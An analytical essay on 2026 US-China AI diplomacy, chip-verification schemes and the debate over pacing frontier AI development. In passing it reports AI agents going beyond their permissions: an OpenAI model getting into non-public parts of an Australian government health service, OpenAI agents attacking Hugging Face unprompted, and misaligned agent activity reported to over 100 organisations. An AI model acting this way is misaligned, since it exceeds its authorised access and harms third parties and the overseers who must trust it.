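The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, had no inspection system. A vaccine laboratory looks much like a weapons laboratory, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing. The contrast with SALT I supports Jervis's emphasis on telling weapons apart.

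These cases show that rivals who talk about a race can still sign treaties. But the Cold War arms race had no finish line, and by 1972 neither side expected to win it by building more missiles. A government that expects the AI race to have a decisive winner has more to lose from a pause. The Soviet Union had also roughly caught up in launchers by 1972, so a freeze left neither side far behind. With AI chips, a freeze at present levels would preserve a large American lead, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept, and equal limits would require Washington to give up that lead.

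### From Geneva to the September summit

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. American officials said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said that they had objected to American restrictions. The two governments held no second round under President Biden.

That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither country was known to be planning otherwise, and there was no way to verify it. But it was specific about the weapons and the decision it covered, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting.

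The Beijing summit of May 2026 produced the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) qualifies with "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts and concludes that they meant different things by it. The Americans emphasised deals, while the Chinese emphasised a doctrine for the relationship. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing had a practical motive for the doctrine, to gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. If so, the November chip rule was the kind of measure Beijing had hoped to avoid.

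The two governments took more concrete steps in September, when Xi visited Washington. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both confirmed they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November.

The United States and China did not agree on what to call their AI dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides would use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

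The dialogue is also unusual because it is linked to trade talks. Taiwan's United Daily News reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September round and that the two countries are preparing the next one within their trade consultations. The two men already negotiate over tariffs, so they can get decisions from their presidents. But either government could easily hold up talks on AI safety to win a concession on trade or chips.

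The incident channel could be useful because AI accidents can look like attacks. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during internal training and evaluation. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or American espionage, and a quick message from Washington might have helped.

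But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who will staff the channel, which incidents count or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. A government may also doubt a warning from the country it suspects of attacking.

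Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list this subject. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could begin with technical information that isn't sensitive, though distrust may hinder even that.

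### What each side says about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The two governments' accounts of what they said about AI differ considerably:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Humans always involved in military decisions that AI makes; no autonomous AI for major military actions | No specific limits |
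| AI safety in general | "Joint guardrails" and moderate regulation | Work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |
| American chip restrictions | Proper restrictions will be in place | Not mentioned |

The military commitment comes from an interview Bessent gave CNBC the next day, and VOA notes that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff (2026), Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reports that he had already said much the same at the White House in September, so by the Chinese account Shenzhen added little.

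Bessent's version is also ambiguous. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a very different standard. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once. Bessent gave no details, and the administration has not explained what would count as enough human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

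The understanding has some value. If Bessent's account is accurate, it covers many more weapons than the 2024 promise, and critics can quote a senior official's public statement if American practice changes. But the 2024 promise was firmer, because both governments described it in the same way.

Since Shenzhen, the two sides have mostly made plans for further talks. United Daily News reported that they had confirmed a round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, but no results seem to have become public by early December. Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who criticises deregulation in the name of the race, proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

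### A chip rule three days before a summit

The United States and China can compete and coordinate in the same week, as Washington and Moscow did in May 1972. The United States issued its rule on rented chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, but the meeting went ahead. Xi met Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. American and Chinese military officers were meanwhile in Shanghai discussing how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea and in the air.

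The timing may reveal little about American strategy towards China. GZERO Media explains the rule largely as a response to public anger over Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of his affair with an alleged Chinese spy. In its view, officials designed the rule to tighten weak controls without antagonising Beijing too much. Chinese officials also had reasons to avoid an argument. GZERO Media quotes Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, as saying that Beijing wants such meetings to be "completely scripted" and to produce no outcomes.

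Coordination between the two governments has been easiest where it doesn't affect who is ahead. Nothing they reported from Shenzhen limits how many chips either country can have or how capable its models can be, whereas Nixon's trip to Moscow produced binding limits on weapons that both sides wanted. In an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that keeping humans in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He also welcomed the new limits on remote access.

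The race framing seems to do the most harm to agreements that would limit the pace of frontier AI development. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By 20 November he was announcing "joint guardrails", but at the same press conference he said "whoever wins SI wins". He has also said he would accept reasonable rules as long as they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A president with these views can agree to a hotline, but would find it much harder to accept limits on the pace of frontier models.

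According to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*, members of Congress want to use the annual defence bill to increase their oversight of chip licences for China and close the remaining cloud loopholes. If those provisions pass, a president would find it harder to offer Beijing chips in return for limits on AI.

### What inspectors could count

If both governments wanted to limit the largest training runs, each would need to know that the other was complying. Chips are a better starting point for checking this than most parts of AI because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories.

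Inspectors could begin where the chips are made. Each processor needs a fixed number of memory stacks, so inspectors could check the number of processors against the number of memory stacks used. Each chip would then go into a register with its serial number and location. Inspectors could visit the declared data centres, count the chips and compare the electricity use with what those chips should need.

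They would also have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors would check whether the records on a random sample of chips matched it. If a share f of the declared chips has broken the rules and inspectors check n of them, then

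chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run, a random check of 300 chips would catch it about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The same sample would work almost as well for ten million chips if the share stayed at 1 per cent, so inspectors would not need to examine every chip.

### Where counting fails

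Inspecting a sample of declared chips cannot find chips that nobody declared. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents. CSIS estimates that the largest American training runs use roughly 100,000 chips, so the difference is enough for 13 runs of that size. Using so many chips in secret would be harder than hiding them in warehouses, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws more than 125 megawatts before cooling. Satellite images and electricity records might reveal such a cluster, although a government could spread the chips over several sites.

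A fixed limit on chips would also become looser over time, much as SALT I's limit on missile launchers did when each missile carried more warheads. If better methods make each chip about three times as effective every year, the same number of chips can do the work of nearly 30 times as many after three years. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction could reopen the argument about who gains.

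Inspectors might also struggle to tell forbidden work from permitted work, because much of training now uses chips in a similar way to answering customers' questions. Shavit's records would help if developers could not tamper with them, but inspectors who saw enough to check the records might learn valuable secrets.

Counting chips would not help verify the commitment that Bessent described after Shenzhen. A drone that requires an operator's permission to fire can have the same hardware as one that doesn't, and its owner could remove that requirement with a software update. Foreign inspectors could watch an exercise, but they could not know what the software would do in a war.

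Export controls make chips harder to count. They give Chinese companies a reason to hide foreign chips and the Chinese government a reason to build a supply chain that outsiders cannot inspect. Half of the AI chips Huawei is expected to make this year do not use high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors would miss them if they checked processor counts against supplies of that memory.

The American defence bill may include a requirement to track licensed chips, which could provide part of a register of chips. But in July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible tracking and remote-shutdown functions in its H20 chip. If only one government can see where the chips are, the other is likely to regard tracking as espionage. Beijing would be more likely to accept tracking as arms control if the register also covered American data centres.

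## Whether the leading country can afford to slow down

An agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit frontier AI would be hard to verify and may never come. Much of the American debate in late 2026 is therefore about how far the United States could slow down by itself. Slowing the development of frontier models to leave time for safety work is usually called pacing. Employees of AI companies published an open letter on pacing in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his own proposal in September.

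### Amodei's limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up AI research, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work.

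His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second would need an exemption from American antitrust law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), because competitors may not normally agree to hold back their products. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the third as having four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

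Amodei expects that, until there is an agreement with China, pacing will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

The leading country can use its lead to make time for safety work. Suppose the United States is 6.5 months ahead and develops AI at half its usual speed, while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so China draws level after 13 months. In that time, American developers make 6.5 months of ordinary progress and gain 6.5 months for safety work, which equals their original lead.

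By this reasoning, chip controls are a safety measure because each month they add to the lead gives American developers another month in which they can work on safety. Amodei wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead. The two aims are compatible in principle, but Beijing has little reason to regard a plan that holds China back as a safety measure. The article cites a game-theoretic preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that describes a scenario called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake. In that model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting,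 but having fewer chips does not. If the model is right, showing Chinese officials what American AI agents did this summer might help pacing more than another chip rule would.

### The second essay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

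Three of the principles concern risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would slow development directly. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could also block models above set capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on compute but does not say what they should be.

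If each wait delayed frontier progress by its full length and China kept its pace, the waits for two or three generations of models would use up most of a 6.5-month lead. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers would keep working with older models in the meantime.

Anthropic now observes its own 14-day wait and has postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this six-week delay "very substantial", given that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, but it could be most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google.

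Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because only the company knew the original date. The article quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. A company that slows down alone loses its place mainly to American rivals, so the second step, coordination among companies, is more urgent than the debate about China suggests.

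### What China loses when America slows down

Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese laboratories would continue at their current pace. In December 2026 ChinaTalk examined this assumption and concluded that the United States could slow down more than many people think without losing its lead, and that it might not need an agreement with China to do so.

Chinese laboratories make savings by following close behind American ones. If the American laboratories slowed down, the Chinese ones could overtake them, but they would then lose those savings.

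Today's capability gap is the wrong measure for deciding how far the United States can slow down, because it reflects Chinese laboratories having American models to follow. The gap is now about seven months, and ChinaTalk estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months if they could not follow those models. The larger figure is a better indication of how fast they could move on their own.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that distillation recovers half of a 13-month lead. If it always recovers half, a one-month delay by American laboratories would reduce the lead their compute would give them without distillation from 13 months to 12. The measured gap would fall only from 6.5 months to 6, because the Chinese laboratories would also lose half a month. At that rate the United States could slow down by 13 months before China drew level, twice what Amodei's rule allows.

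If distillation is instead always worth 6.5 months, however close China comes, then Amodei's limit is correct. But a laboratory that has caught up has nothing left to copy, so the benefit must eventually shrink. The answer is probably somewhere in between. MTS Live's *America First* suggests that American pacing would slow open models from the rest of the world in a similar way, though it calls this speculation.

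### Limits on compute

ChinaTalk's first case is a limit on what goes into AI development, such as a cap on compute or on using AI to automate research. Since models improve with multiples of compute, a large cut costs fewer months than one might expect. Halving the American laboratories' 16-fold advantage leaves a ratio of 8, and the formula for turning compute into months gives

13 × ln(8) / ln(16) = 13 × 3/4 = 9.75 months

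If American laboratories gave up half their compute, they would lose only a quarter of their lead. The measured gap after distillation would be about 4.9 months if distillation closes half of the lead, or 3.25 months if it always closes 6.5 months. Both results are consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion that the laboratories would lose a chunk of their lead, but probably not all of it.

By the same arithmetic, though, the cap would slow American AI development only a little. It would delay American models by 3.25 months, shortening the lead by the same amount, and safety researchers would gain no more time than that. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, gaining a whole year would take a 13-fold cut in compute, which would reduce the lead from 13 months to one.

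A cap may also set a laboratory back more than the formula implies, because with fewer chips it can run fewer experiments and will find better methods more slowly for as long as the cap lasts. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, guesses that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast. By that estimate, halving the American laboratory's compute would slow its research by about 30 per cent and still leave it faster than the Chinese laboratory.

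Parrack's compute ratio of 3.5 is far below IFP's 16. At the same growth rate, the formula gives a lead of just under six months before accounting for distillation, and halving the leader's compute reduces that to less than three. Whether the leading country could accept a cap without giving up too much of its lead depends a lot on which laboratories one compares.

Parrack himself thinks a lead measured in months is the wrong thing to protect. He puts the American advantage in total compute at 9 to 1, and points out that a country with more chips can run more AI even if its rival's models are equally good. If China used half its compute for research, an American laboratory could match that effort and leave the United States with 17 times as much compute as China for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5). If three American laboratories each matched it, the United States would still have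 15 times as much.

He also argues that pacing may cause little net delay, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI lost weeks or months to pauses and a cancelled release in 2026, and has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. This supports his argument only if slower development would have prevented the accidents, which is plausible but hard to show.

### Later releases

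In ChinaTalk's second case, American laboratories keep building at full speed but spend longer testing each model before releasing it. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before, but thinks American regulation is heading this way.

ChinaTalk estimates that China is seven months behind the best released American models and about nine months behind the best models inside American laboratories. If American laboratories delayed releases by six months but kept developing models, and Chinese laboratories kept progressing at the same pace, China would be only one month behind the released models. Newspapers would probably report that it had almost caught up, though it would still be about nine months behind the unreleased models. But Chinese laboratories would also have no new American models to learn from during those six months. If that set them back six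 months, China would remain seven months behind the released models and fall about 15 months behind the unreleased ones.

ChinaTalk expects a result between these extremes, in which the true gap holds steady or grows and American companies lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones.

A release delay would therefore put a country at little disadvantage against China, but it would also do little about the danger that worries Amodei most. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release, and a model can help build its successor without being released. A delay works better against misuse by the public. ChinaTalk notes that a delay could be combined with limits on inputs.

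### Theft, Beijing and automated research

An American slowdown would slow China only if Chinese laboratories depend on what American companies release, but a spy who steals a model's parameters gets the results of its training at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while rivals can copy models and secrets, and doubts that companies can keep out a determined state without government help. A slowdown would make stolen models more useful, because they would stay near the frontier for longer, but it would also give companies time to improve their security. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems, which suggests that its security needed a lot of work.

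Anthropic says its new safeguards against distillation have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. If those results last, the American lead should grow. But an American slowdown would do less to hold back Chinese laboratories that had already lost access to American models, so the United States cannot count in full both the larger lead and the slowdown's effect on China.

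The safeguards against copying are weakest for programming. A developer can hide a model's reasoning, but not the edits it makes and the commands it runs on a customer's machine. ChinaTalk thinks that programming is where Chinese laboratories have learned the most from American models and are closest to matching them. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

China could respond to an American slowdown by making AGI a national priority and moving its existing chips into a single laboratory, which would reduce the American advantage at the frontier even if China obtained no new chips. Parrack treats this as the first objection to his argument. China has not pooled its chips so far, but it has not yet faced a deliberate American slowdown.

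Automated research could turn a few months' difference into a wide gap in capability, which would make any mistake more serious. An American developer obeying a 60-day wait might give up the most valuable 60 days of its lead. But a Chinese laboratory would have far fewer chips to run automated researchers on, so it would be unlikely to overtake suddenly unless it had stolen a model.

### How large a lead would be enough

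Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, doubts that any lead will satisfy people who want the United States to have one before it slows down. On a trip to Washington, she heard several times that the country should get further ahead first so that it could pace itself more comfortably. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Qian thinks the obstacle to slowing down is mostly psychological. When benchmarks show China behind, people point to another Chinese advantage, often talent, electricity or data, that might soon close the gap. She argues that none of these would change who leads during a period of pacing.

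On talent, she cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute for experiments. The retention figure is good evidence against a brain drain, but we learn little from it about researchers who never left China, including many of those who built DeepSeek's models.

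China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China has less per person. The per-person figure seems irrelevant, since a data centre needs spare capacity nearby, and China has that. Her better argument is that electricity is useless for AI without chips, which China lacks.

Large amounts of raw data matter mainly for pretraining. Qian cites estimates that pretraining's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic will fall from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent in late 2026. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and the big Chinese platforms keep outsiders from collecting their data, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same web data. Later training requires specialised data, and the Chinese industry that produces it is still young.

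Her evidence shows that these advantages are smaller than people fear, but it doesn't establish her claim that no lead would ever be enough. That claim would be disproved if someone said in advance what lead they wanted and agreed to slow down once the country had it.

In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, its target was a US lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic set this as an aim for export controls and did not promise to slow down once the lead was reached. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that the contest will be decided within about two years. If it lasts longer, the United States would have to keep rebuilding its lead even as slowing down reduced it.

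The lead required depends on the delay one wants, on how much China slows down in response, and on the reserve one insists on keeping:

lead needed = reserve + delay × (1 − s)

Here s is the share of each month's American delay that China loses as well. With a reserve of three months, an arbitrary choice, Amodei's extra year or two would require these leads:

| Share of the delay that China loses too | Lead needed for one extra year | Lead needed for two extra years |
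|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 27 months |
| Half | 9 months | 15 months |
| Three-quarters | 6 months | 9 months |

If each month that the United States slows down also delays China by half a month, the United States could just about take an extra year now without losing its lead, counting unreleased models as ChinaTalk does. If the slowdown doesn't delay China at all, even a lead at the lower end of Anthropic's target would be too small.

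The fear that Qian describes affects how much of its lead a country wants to keep in reserve. People who raise that amount whenever the lead grows will never have enough to slow down, so anyone who says "get ahead first" should say how many months of lead they would keep, and what the lead is in. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why we should expect the United States to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of strength irrelevant.

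### Those who reject pacing

President Trump rejected slowing down within days of Amodei's first essay. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he said the United States must not lose its lead over China, and according to Mint he called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, said of a possible Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". For someone who believes this, no reserve is large enough, and every month of delay is a risk with little benefit. Trump later talked of "joint guardrails" with China, but these did not include slowing frontier development.

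Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, instead called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The two accounts can't both be right about who would gain, and the Chinese complaint fits the parts of the plan about chips and distillation better than the part about slowing down.

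Some opponents worry more about the regulator than about China. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei would apply his law only to frontier companies, which spares small firms the cost but gives the few companies it covers a strong incentive to shape it.

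Others reject pacing because they think it is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, so he sees China as a weaker reason not to pause.

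Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project accepts that the lead is short, but in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) he expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible lead over China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. That fallback is close to Amodei's rule, but the two disagree about whether the United States should stop before it has China's agreement, and whether a year or two of safety work would be enough.
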